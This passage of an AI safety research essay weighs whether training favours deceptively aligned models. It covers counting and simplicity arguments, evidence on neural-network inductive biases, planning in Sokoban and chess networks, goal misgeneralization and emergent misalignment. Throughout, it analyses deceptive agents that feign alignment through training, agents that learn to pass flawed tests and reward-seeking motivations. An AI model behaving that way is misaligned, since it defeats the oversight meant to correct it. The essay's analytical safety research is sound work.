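The parody leaves out the memorised data. A maze agent that stands still in every new maze must also store 400,000 bits of routes for the thousand training mazes. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's post makes a similar point by imagining the network as a one-megabyte program file. A table of training data might fill half the file, leaving half a megabyte for arbitrary comments that don't affect what the program does. A short program that generalises leaves nearly the whole megabyte free for comments, so vastly more files contain the short program, and choosing a file at random would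 favour it.

The same reasoning explains why another commenter calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". Suppose the network has 100 bits of space for a goal. A 7-bit goal leaves 93 bits free and a 57-bit goal leaves 43, so 2^50 times as many settings of the 100 bits contain the shorter goal. Choosing the bits at random therefore gives the same odds as halving a policy's probability for each extra bit.

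Hubinger's argument and the parody each compare only one part of a policy. The memorising and generalising networks obviously differ in the part that the parody leaves out. Hubinger gives a reason to think that the parts his argument leaves out are equal: every successful agent needs the same understanding and abilities. The parody therefore doesn't refute Hubinger's argument, but the argument depends heavily on that reason.

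*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post, raises a different problem, which is that counting goals, programs or parameter settings may give different results. It compares this to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if the chord is drawn between two random endpoints, 1/2 if it is drawn at a right angle to a radius through a random point on that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. For AI, the right choice of what to count depends on how training works. In the comments, the author adds that most possible DNA sequences for animals as intelligent as mice might produce creatures without legs, but natural selection readily produces legs.

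Belrose later described the attack on goal slots as "an argument in the alternative". Belrose and Pope mainly claim that one shouldn't infer probabilities from counts at all, and they criticise goal slots to rule out the most plausible defence of such inferences. In the same discussion, Hubinger acknowledged having no airtight mathematical proof that deception is likely in neural networks and defended description length as a simple framework for reasoning about the question.

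If networks have no separate goal component, one can still compare the lengths of whole policies, but one can't change the goal and hold everything else fixed. The shortness of a goal would then be no reason to expect an agent that pursues it, whether that is an aligned agent with the intended goal or a deceptive one with the goal "collect gold coins".

### Predicting motivations from what training rewards

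*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) avoids this dispute by using "motivation" only to describe behaviour. In this sense, an AI has a motivation for X if it tends to choose actions that it believes will lead to X, whatever the mechanism. A motivation gains influence when it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it.

In their basic model, several kinds of motivation earn the maximum reward in training. An AI may seek reward or something closely tied to it. It may have a long-term goal that requires getting through training, like Hubinger's deceptive agent. Or it may have a patchwork of narrower motivations that together earn it, perhaps one for each type of reward the developers use.

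The motivation the developers intended may do worse than all of these. If some of the tests that grade a coding agent contain errors, an agent that wants to write correct code earns less reward than one that wants to pass the tests. Training can therefore favour one of two equally capable agents even if their goals are equally long.

Mallen and Shlegeris say simplicity is one of several influences on which of the successful motivations an AI ends up with. One general motivation might need fewer parameters than a patchwork of motivations, which would favour reward-seeking and deception. But they note that people who discuss simplicity here usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, not of all the weights involved in pursuing it.

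In one example, a preference for short goals would favour a deceptive agent, but a preference for simple policies could change that agent's goal. The deceptive agent contains some machinery for recognising when to stop pursuing reward. If the occasion to stop never arises in training, the policy would be simpler without this machinery, and the agent might gradually come to pursue reward for its own sake.

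What an AI tries during training also affects which motivations it ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris say that many current models probably finish training without learning to exploit flaws in their rewards because they never happened to try. These models stay closer to the behaviour they learned earlier from predicting text. Mallen and Shlegeris compare reward to evidence that updates a prior. Reward shifts the probabilities of different motivations, but the motivation that earns the most reward isn't necessarily the most likely result.

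*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) says the model leaves out an important factor, the effect of an AI's own reflection on its goals. Hubinger's comparison leaves this out too. It ranks the goals that training might produce, but an agent that later reconsidered its goal might not keep it.

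## What kind of simplicity does neural-network training favour?

A goal that is 50 bits shorter could give an agent an overwhelming advantage or almost none, depending on how strongly training favours short policies and which kind of length it responds to. One way to look for such preferences is to give a network data that fit two rules and see which one it learns. In an example from *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the training shapes of one kind are all blue and those of the other kind are all red. When tested with the colours swapped, trained networks consistently sort by colour and ignore shape. Training therefore favours the colour rule, but "sort by colour" is no shorter than "sort by shape", so the result provides little evidence about whether training favours simplicity.

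A better test needs a large set of functions to compare and a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on which functions training produces. Researchers have mostly asked which functions a network computes when its parameters are random, and then whether training changes how likely each function is.

### Random networks and trained ones

The early evidence comes from a very small network. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function of them can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 such functions (about 3 × 10^38). They drew random parameters for the network up to ten billion times and counted how often each function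 came up.

The rth most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one had a probability of about 1 per cent. If all functions were equally likely, practically none would have come up twice. If the 1/(89r) rule holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion samples can reveal only about the first ten.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which works like a file compressor and gives a low score to strings that keep repeating earlier patterns. All the common functions had low scores. Probability also correlated with other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function.

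Training could in principle override these odds. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training a larger network a million times to sort 10,000 images of handwritten digits into even and odd. They stopped each run when the network made no errors on these images, then recorded how it labelled 100 new ones, which can be labelled in 2^100 (about 10^30) ways. For comparison, they estimated which labellings would result from drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training images. Such draws are far too rare to collect directly, so they took a million samples from an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

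The two methods produced 913 labellings in common. These made up 97.70 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the random samples, and a few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of each. The average error on new images was 1.88 per cent with training and 1.61 per cent with random sampling. The match was also close for several other training methods and for images of clothing, and reasonable for film reviews. Most of the preference therefore seems to come from the network's architecture rather than from gradient descent.

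This experiment measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images whose label would change under some slight alteration. Probable labellings had low ratios. The ratio measures how smooth a function is, which is only loosely related to program length. The experiment also can't distinguish two networks that agree on the 100 test images and differ everywhere else.

Hubinger cites this work as evidence that training reaches much the same solution whatever route it takes. Another piece of evidence is "grokking", in which a network learning arithmetic performs badly on new sums for a long time and then settles on an exact method. Other evidence suggests that the route does matter. Copies of the language model BERT given the same further training sometimes performed very differently on new tasks, and reinforcement learning with the same set-up can succeed on one run and fail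 on another. Hubinger leans slightly towards the view that the route doesn't matter much. To the extent that it does, no measure of the final policy's simplicity can predict what training will produce.

### Is the theoretical bound trivial?

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain their results with a bound from information theory. If C(f) is an estimate of the description length of a function f, the probability that a random network computes f is

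P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·C(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

Carlsmith worries that this may be close to trivial. For any probability distribution, one can construct a code that gives short labels to probable items, so a function with a probability of 1/8 gets a 3-bit label. Probable functions would then have short descriptions under any distribution, so we would learn nothing about neural networks in particular from the bound.

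Part of the answer is that the label only makes sense to someone who knows the distribution, so a complete description has to include that as well:

K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(distribution) + c.

A distribution designed to produce one particular complicated function would need a long description, but a short program can describe the distribution for a neural network by specifying how to connect the units and draw the parameters. A network drawn this way can't often compute functions much more complicated than that program.

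But the bound only sets an upper limit on each function's probability. A distribution that makes all functions equally likely also satisfies it, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that any bias exists. For their own small network, the strict version of the bound is practically uninformative, because a program describing the network probably takes several hundred bits, while no function of seven inputs needs much more than 128. The case for a simplicity bias therefore rests on the measurements, which Carlsmith finds more substantive because they use a measure of complexity that is independent of the network.

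### What happens when the bias is weaker

A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't show that the simplicity bias makes networks work well on new data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether it does by varying the bias. They used networks whose preference for simple functions weakens as their initial parameters become more spread out. They trained strongly and weakly biased versions on 64 of the 128 combinations of seven inputs and tested them on the other 64.

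About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better on the remaining inputs than guessing at random. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The same pattern appeared with larger networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs.

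The weakly biased network's preference for simplicity was still strong by ordinary standards, with its simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this wasn't enough to outweigh the greater number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it takes two extra bits to halve the probability, each function of complexity 100 is 2^40 times less likely than each function of complexity 20. But there are 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so the network computes one of them about a trillion times as often as it computes one of complexity 20.

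The strongly biased network was close to the point where the effects cancel, which is the steepest case in the earlier comparison of goals. In that case, a goal 50 bits shorter is favoured by odds of about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith's observation that 50 parameters are a tiny share of a large network is therefore not very reassuring by itself.

However, these experiments measure the complexity of everything the network does, not the length of a component inside it. Two goals that differ by 50 bits may produce equally irregular behaviour by the Lempel-Ziv measure, since most of the irregularity comes from the world. The 2025 paper suggests that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from other preferences that the training method adds.

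### Counting the parameter settings that work

For large networks, nobody can list the possible functions and count how often each appears. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings do the same thing, provides a measure that depends only on the neighbourhood of one solution. It is based on the volume of nearby parameter settings that work almost as well as the solution, and on how quickly this volume shrinks as the standard for "almost" gets stricter.

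Suppose a network has two parameters, and its extra error is the square of its distance from the best setting. The settings with an extra error below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so making the requirement 100 times stricter reduces the area 100 times. If only one of the parameters affects the error, the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The same change then reduces the area only 10 times. In general, the volume is roughly

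V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

leaving out a factor that changes more slowly. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. If all d parameters matter independently, λ is d/2. In neural networks it is usually smaller, because many changes to the parameters make no difference.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this volume to description length. Someone sending a solution to another person doesn't have to specify every parameter exactly. They can instead identify a region where all settings work about equally well, and a larger region takes fewer bits to identify. The paper proves that, for a model that can represent the true source of the data, there is a code that sends n data points using about λ log n more bits than if both people already knew the source.

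They then checked whether λ predicts how far one can compress real networks. They took Pythia, a family of public language models, at many stages of training and in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each, they rounded the parameters to a grid and looked for the coarsest grid that kept the increase in error below a fixed limit. The theory predicts that the bits needed per parameter are about

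(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε),

so networks with a higher λ should need finer grids. They did, and for much of training the relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98. Some stages of training didn't fit the line. The estimates of λ also depend on how one sets up the calculation, and nobody knows the true values for networks of this size.

In these models, λ rose during training, so the networks became more complex as they learned. This is consistent with a simplicity bias, because such a bias favours simpler solutions among those that fit the data equally well and doesn't require networks to become simpler over time.

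The theory also describes how simplicity competes with accuracy. With n training examples, Bayesian learning prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n × (average error) + λ · ln n,

to a first approximation. Suppose one solution has a λ of 100 and another has a λ of 1,000 but an average error that is lower by 0.001. The simpler solution wins until there are about 15 million examples, after which the more accurate one does. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) sees a danger in this for AI safety. If developers try to teach a system complicated human values, many sets of training data may lead it to a simpler substitute that is slightly less accurate and much more dangerous. The prediction is strictly about Bayesian learning, so its force for real systems depends on how closely gradient descent resembles it.

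Carlsmith's worry about triviality also applies here. If a solution counts as simple when a large volume of parameter settings implements it, then it follows from the definition that random sampling tends to find simple solutions. The compression experiments matter because they relate that volume to something that can be measured separately. They still measure simplicity relative to a particular architecture, and a function that is simple for one kind of network may be complex for another.

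### Limits and penalties on computation

None of this evidence involves a penalty for running time. An ordinary network sends every input through the same layers, so it does the same amount of computation whichever function it has learned. Hubinger therefore describes speed as "more of a hard cap than a soft bias". A procedure that needs 5,000 sequential steps doesn't fit in a 100-layer network, but one that needs 90 steps does, and it isn't penalised for being slower than one that needs 10.

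Models that reason in text before answering can spend more time on harder problems, because they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token requires another pass through the network. Developers can penalise this extra time during training. For example, the reward could be 1 for a correct answer minus 0.0001 for each token. An extra 1,000 tokens then increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. This penalty resembles KT more than Kt because it is proportional to the number of tokens, not to the logarithm of that number.

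Hubinger thinks that reasoning in text may create a preference for low average running time, since a model would tend to use the shortest reasoning that solves each problem. Like other penalties on average time, this would discourage deception on easy problems, but on hard problems that require a lot of reasoning anyway, deception might still be the easiest way to do well. When a questioner asked why such a preference should lead to good performance on new data, Hubinger replied that it might not.

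A length penalty could harm performance by teaching a model to stop by a fixed length instead of checking its answer. Suppose no training puzzle needs more than 500 tokens. One model checks its answer and continues if it is wrong, while another always stops by 500 tokens without checking. Both solve every training puzzle, but if checking takes 50 tokens, the first model loses 0.005 of reward each time. The penalty therefore favours the second model, which will fail on a puzzle that needs 800 tokens. To detect this effect, experimenters would have to test models trained with and without the penalty on puzzles harder than those in training.

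A length penalty also does not penalise all computation. A model can shorten its text by doing more within each pass or by storing more conclusions in its parameters. Hubinger and colleagues expect time penalties in general to cause this shift from search to heuristics, but total computation may fall proportionally less than the number of tokens.

### Double descent and the case against speed

Hubinger's evidence that selecting for speed generalises badly comes from double descent, a pattern in how a network's error on new data changes as the network gets larger. The error falls at first, rises to a peak around the size at which the network can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with image classifiers trained with 15 per cent of the labels wrong. The same pattern can appear as one network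 trains for longer.

Hubinger considers language models of different sizes trained to translate. The smallest one that fits the training data almost perfectly should be roughly the one that does so with the least computation, yet it has about the worst error on new data. Hubinger concludes that the patterns in real data have short descriptions but not necessarily fast ones. A larger network has more computation available, so it can use a slower but simpler algorithm. Hubinger had argued in an earlier post, *Inductive biases stick around*, that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) partly agrees, saying that larger models can be more compressible past the size at which error on new data peaks.

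The weak point is the use of size as a proxy for speed. In a standard network, each parameter is used in about one multiplication per input (or per token), so the number of parameters does track total computation. But it also limits how much the network can store. A small network has to be both short and fast, and its poor performance doesn't show which restriction caused it. Moreover, the models in the translation experiment differed in the width of their internal representation, and a wider layer does more work in parallel without allowing a longer chain of steps. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of circuit size than of running time.

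Experiments could separate the effects of computation and parameter count by using networks that apply the same layer several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. They could also use networks that activate only some of their parameters for each input, which adds parameters with little extra computation. If double descent is about speed, the peak in test error should depend on computation even when the number of parameters stays the same.

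Another explanation of the peak doesn't involve slow algorithms. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* points out that double descent also occurs in linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the true value is always 0, but noise makes measurements at positions 1.0 and 1.1 come out as 0.1 and −0.1. Only one straight line passes through both points, and it predicts −17.9 at position 10. A model with only just enough parameters to fit its data has no alternative to this kind of solution. A model with more parameters has many exact fits, and training can find a less extreme one. The larger model therefore does better, even though no linear model carries out a long chain of reasoning.

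The peak may also be uncommon in practice. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019; evhub is Hubinger's username) objected that it appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) likewise says the peak is not expected when developers stop training early, and notes that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it. Hubinger answers that removing the peak wouldn't change what it reveals about which models training favours. That is fair, but the explanation from linear models doesn't involve speed.

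Hubinger predicts that if one went through possible solutions from simplest to most complex, instead of from smallest network to largest, the first to fit the data would also generalise best, and there would be no peak. Mingard and colleagues tested almost exactly this in their 2025 experiments on seven-input functions. They discarded every function above a chosen complexity and gradually raised the limit. The error on new inputs was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, which is also about where the networks could first fit the training data. As the limit rose further, the error of the strongly biased network barely changed. This supports Hubinger's view that simplicity generalises well, at least for simple functions in a tiny system. It doesn't show that speed generalises badly, because the experiment didn't vary running time.

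### Which formal measure comes closest?

Experiments on functions of seven inputs can't distinguish the formal measures of simplicity. A table of all the answers has only 128 entries, so every function has a short program, a fast program and a small circuit. The Lempel-Ziv measure is also limited, because a string with a low score has a program that is both short and, since decompression is quick, fast. Functions with short but very slow programs usually score about as high as random ones, so these experiments can't show that networks favour them.

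Pure description length can't be the right measure for an ordinary network. Some functions have short programs but need circuits larger than the network, so the network can't compute them. The closest match is description length relative to the architecture, with a hard limit on computation. This measure counts the bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough, and running time below the limit doesn't add to it.

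This measure partly resembles circuit size, because an ordinary network, like a circuit, has no loops and must store an operation again for each layer that repeats it. In the maze example, the search updates the map up to 4,096 times. Suppose a network uses the same parameters for every cell of the map but needs a separate 100-bit copy of the update rule for each layer. The search then takes about 410,000 bits, which is less than storing routes at 400 bits each once there are about 1,025 mazes. The corresponding figures were 11 mazes for description length and about 42,000 for circuit size. A network with only 100 layers couldn't carry out this search.

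A model that reasons in text reuses the same parameters for every token, so it has to store the update rule only once and can apply it as often as the length of its text allows. For such a model, the number of mazes at which searching becomes shorter should be much closer to 11. If developers also penalise each token during training, the measure becomes more like KT.

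## Do trained networks carry compact goals into new situations?

Claim (a) of the extrapolation argument is that training yields a policy that pursues a goal, not a set of stored responses. Networks that reuse their layers are a good place to look for evidence of this, because they can store a search procedure compactly. The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

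### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search or model of the game. Its network has three layers, which run three times before each move and keep a memory from one move to the next.

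To look for plans, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes applied to the board itself, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves. The predictions formed routes on the board that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, another replaced it. The routes also became more accurate if the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move.

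A network may contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the agent's plans to see whether its behaviour changed. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. When they changed the activity in the last layer to represent the long route, the agent took it in 98.8 per cent of walking trials and 80.6 per cent of box-pushing trials. Random changes of about the same size led it to take the long route in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials, respectively.

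*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism in a similar agent. The agent's network stores 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold parts of a plan. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The connections between channels extend a path one square at a time, so they encode what a push does to a box's position, which is part of a world model. Walls contribute negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two paths for the same box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

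When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number of levels solved by only 10.5 per cent. Doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random still reduced the number by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Some path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict moves from there to the end of the level.

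This is strong evidence for (a), at least in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent optimises for an objective of its own, as in the systems Hubinger and colleagues described. But that objective isn't quite the training reward. The reward deducted 0.1 for every step, which favours short solutions, whereas the numbers in the path channels don't depend on a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

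The agent's preference for short paths comes from how its search spreads, and changing the search can reverse that preference without changing what the agent values. An observer might reasonably say that the agent wants to solve each level in as few steps as possible, but the part about taking few steps describes its planner.

Both studies use a game whose rules are the same on every square, which suits this kind of network. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network of a different design. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

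### Look-ahead in chess, and what overrides it

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied only the network, which has 15 layers and picks a move in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve these.

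For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that mattered a lot for the best move. They then copied the network's activity for a single square in the changed position into the network while it was processing the original. In the middle layers, one of the most important squares was the one where the player's next move after the current one would land. Copying the activity for that square typically lowered the odds of the correct move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most influential square with no obvious role in the puzzle, the equivalent fall was from 50 to about 37 per cent. A probe predicted where the later move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random parameters.

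The look-ahead extends somewhat further than this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves of a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was hard to detect. Seven moves include about four of the player's own. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it considers alternatives. The strength of these effects varied widely with the type of position.

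Chess is a favourable case for finding look-ahead. Leela's developers train the network to predict the results of an external search, so it learns to imitate a planner. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles that are hard to solve by rules of thumb, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

Even when Leela's chess network looks ahead, the look-ahead may not decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles the network solves, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87.3 per cent of these puzzles called for a sacrifice.

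To test whether caution caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, the adjusted network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. They also ran the search that supplies the network's training targets, and it favoured the right move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles where the network had dropped it. Training on those targets would therefore have corrected the network if such positions had come up often enough.

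Leela's network both searches and stores responses, which claim (a) treats as alternatives. A stored preference for safety works well in ordinary games but can override the network's correct calculation in an unusual position. Someone who found the look-ahead and predicted that the network would play the resulting move would be wrong in such positions, which are the ones that matter for the extrapolation argument.

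### Coins, cheese and keys

The standard experiment on claim (b), that the agent's goal is the one we have in mind, uses a video game called CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

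Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often in testing, and raising that percentage reduced the errors further. Two per cent can still be a lot of evidence, because in a training set of 100,000 levels it amounts to 2,000 in which an agent that just runs right may get no reward. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

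Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it still went to the corner when they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. This helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, though the corner was an unreliable place to find cheese even at much smaller sizes.

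The agents learned "go right" instead of "get the coin", though the two goals are about equally short in English. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that rely on features the network picks up easily, or that provide more frequent feedback than the real goal. Their other experiments fit this explanation better than they fit any ranking of goals by length. In one, an agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It followed colour, as the networks that sorted coloured shapes did, and chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

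In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half. Keys were only a means to the reward, but they occurred more often than the reward did.

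The CoinRun agent doesn't appear to have a single consistent goal. It has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The reward was for getting the coin, but the critic's estimates were highest at the wall that ends each level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. If the actor shared the critic's apparent goal of reaching the wall, it should have stopped there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials.

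These experiments identify goals from behaviour alone. Running right and jumping over obstacles may not require any search, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate an internal optimiser. CoinRun is a clear case of a short summary that fits training perfectly and fails outside it, but it may be weak evidence about agents that plan. The Sokoban agent does plan, and the known gap between its objective and its reward is harmless.

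Later work tried to correct the goal after training. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that used a method called ACE to keep learning on levels where the coin had been moved. The agent received no information about reward on those levels, but it reportedly learned to go for the coin. This would be useful if it works in general, since developers often can't supply rewards in new situations. But the agent changed after it encountered the new levels, so the result doesn't show a goal carrying over unaided.

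### Narrow training and broad harm in language models

Language models provide a different test of (b). If developers train a model further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as computer code with security holes or bad medical advice, it may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training data fit both a narrow disposition ("give bad medical advice") and a general one ("be harmful"), and models often acquire the general one.

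Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. They found that a model can learn the narrow disposition, but only if training adds a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The general disposition was more efficient than the narrow one, meaning that it fitted the training data better for a given amount of change to the network. It was also more stable, in that random disturbances to the change worsened the fit less.

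Efficiency in this sense resembles conditional description length. A language model has already learned from its training text what harmful advice and harmful characters are like, so a small change is enough to specify them. A model that is harmful only about medicine needs that change plus a restriction, just as a maze agent that sits down in large mazes needs an extra clause. This is some of the best evidence that training favors a goal without exceptions over one with them, although in this case an exception would have limited the harm.

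The general disposition has limits, however. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the harmful training data. After training, models gave more harmful answers to prompts close to the data than to distant ones. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. The pattern appeared in many layers, but Li and colleagues reported the layer with the best result and averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker.

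If the models had simply switched to a harmful character, distance shouldn't matter much. Li and colleagues checked this by instructing ordinary models to be evil. The average correlation was only −0.08 for these models, compared with −0.75 for four models trained on insecure code. The correlation did vary widely among the models told to be evil.

The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, this cut the rate of harmful answers by about half. A description such as "the model learned to be harmful" leaves out the format, so it gives no reason to expect the drop.

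Li and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice changed models' internal activity in similar directions (a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1). The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero, although earlier work had suggested that different kinds of harmful training change a model's internal activity in much the same direction. A model trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 4.48 per cent of a standard set of questions. Removing the medical-advice direction from this model lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 per cent.

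The two studies are compatible because training can favour a disposition that is broader than its data without favouring one that applies everywhere. For the extrapolation argument, this means a short description may predict behaviour well in situations close to training and progressively worse in more distant ones. Li and colleagues studied only training on fixed examples, so their results may not hold for models that learn by trial and error.

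### When the goal carries over but the competence doesn't

An agent that fails in a new situation may have the wrong goal, or it may no longer be able to act competently. Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' agent-and-device test to separate these cases in a simple grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and wandered when it started elsewhere. The second policy violates claim (a) and also claim (c), that the agent's knowledge and planning still work.

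The Sokoban agent shows how (c) can fail by itself. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network trained on 10×10 boards that could not solve a 16×16 level with a long zigzag path. A 1.2-fold increase in the strength of the connections that extend its paths let it solve that level and similar ones of up to 25×25, and a 1.4-fold increase let it solve a 40×40 level. (The part of the network that selects moves accepts only the original board size, so they had to use a substitute for it.) The network already had a suitable objective and search procedure, but its plans weren't stable over such long paths, a problem that examining its goal of getting boxes onto targets would not have revealed.

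Another way to test transfer is to carry over only the goal. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) inferred reward functions from demonstrations, then used them to train new policies in changed environments. They moved the walls of a small maze so that the agent had to go round the other side, and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot so that it needed a new gait. Policies copied from the original environments did badly in both tests. In the maze, policies trained on the inferred rewards did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. With the damaged robot, they fell well short of that but still did far better than the copied policies.

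The inferred rewards transferred only if they depended on the agent's position and not on its actions. A reward for particular actions can fit the demonstrations just as well, but it tends to encode facts about the old environment, such as how the wall was placed.

These results support Ng and Russell's claim that a reward function is a more transferable definition of a task than a policy is, but they don't show that trained agents transfer. Each new policy was trained in the changed environment, while an agent facing an untested situation gets no such training. The copied policy is the closest the experiment comes to such an agent, and it failed.

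### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If an AI system competently pursues a wrong goal, its errors should point the same way each time. If its planning breaks down, they may be scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which is more common in language models. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

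error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0, while a model whose answers are right on average but vary from one attempt to the next scores 1.

The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared within single questions. When Hägele and colleagues split a model's answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half, the longer answers were much more incoherent but about equally accurate.

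The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. In one family of models, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even as models become more reliable, because bias can fall faster than variance. Suppose a small model has 5 units of error from bias and 5 from variance, and a large one has 0.5 and 1.5. The large model has a fifth of the total error, but its incoherence is 75 per cent instead of 50.

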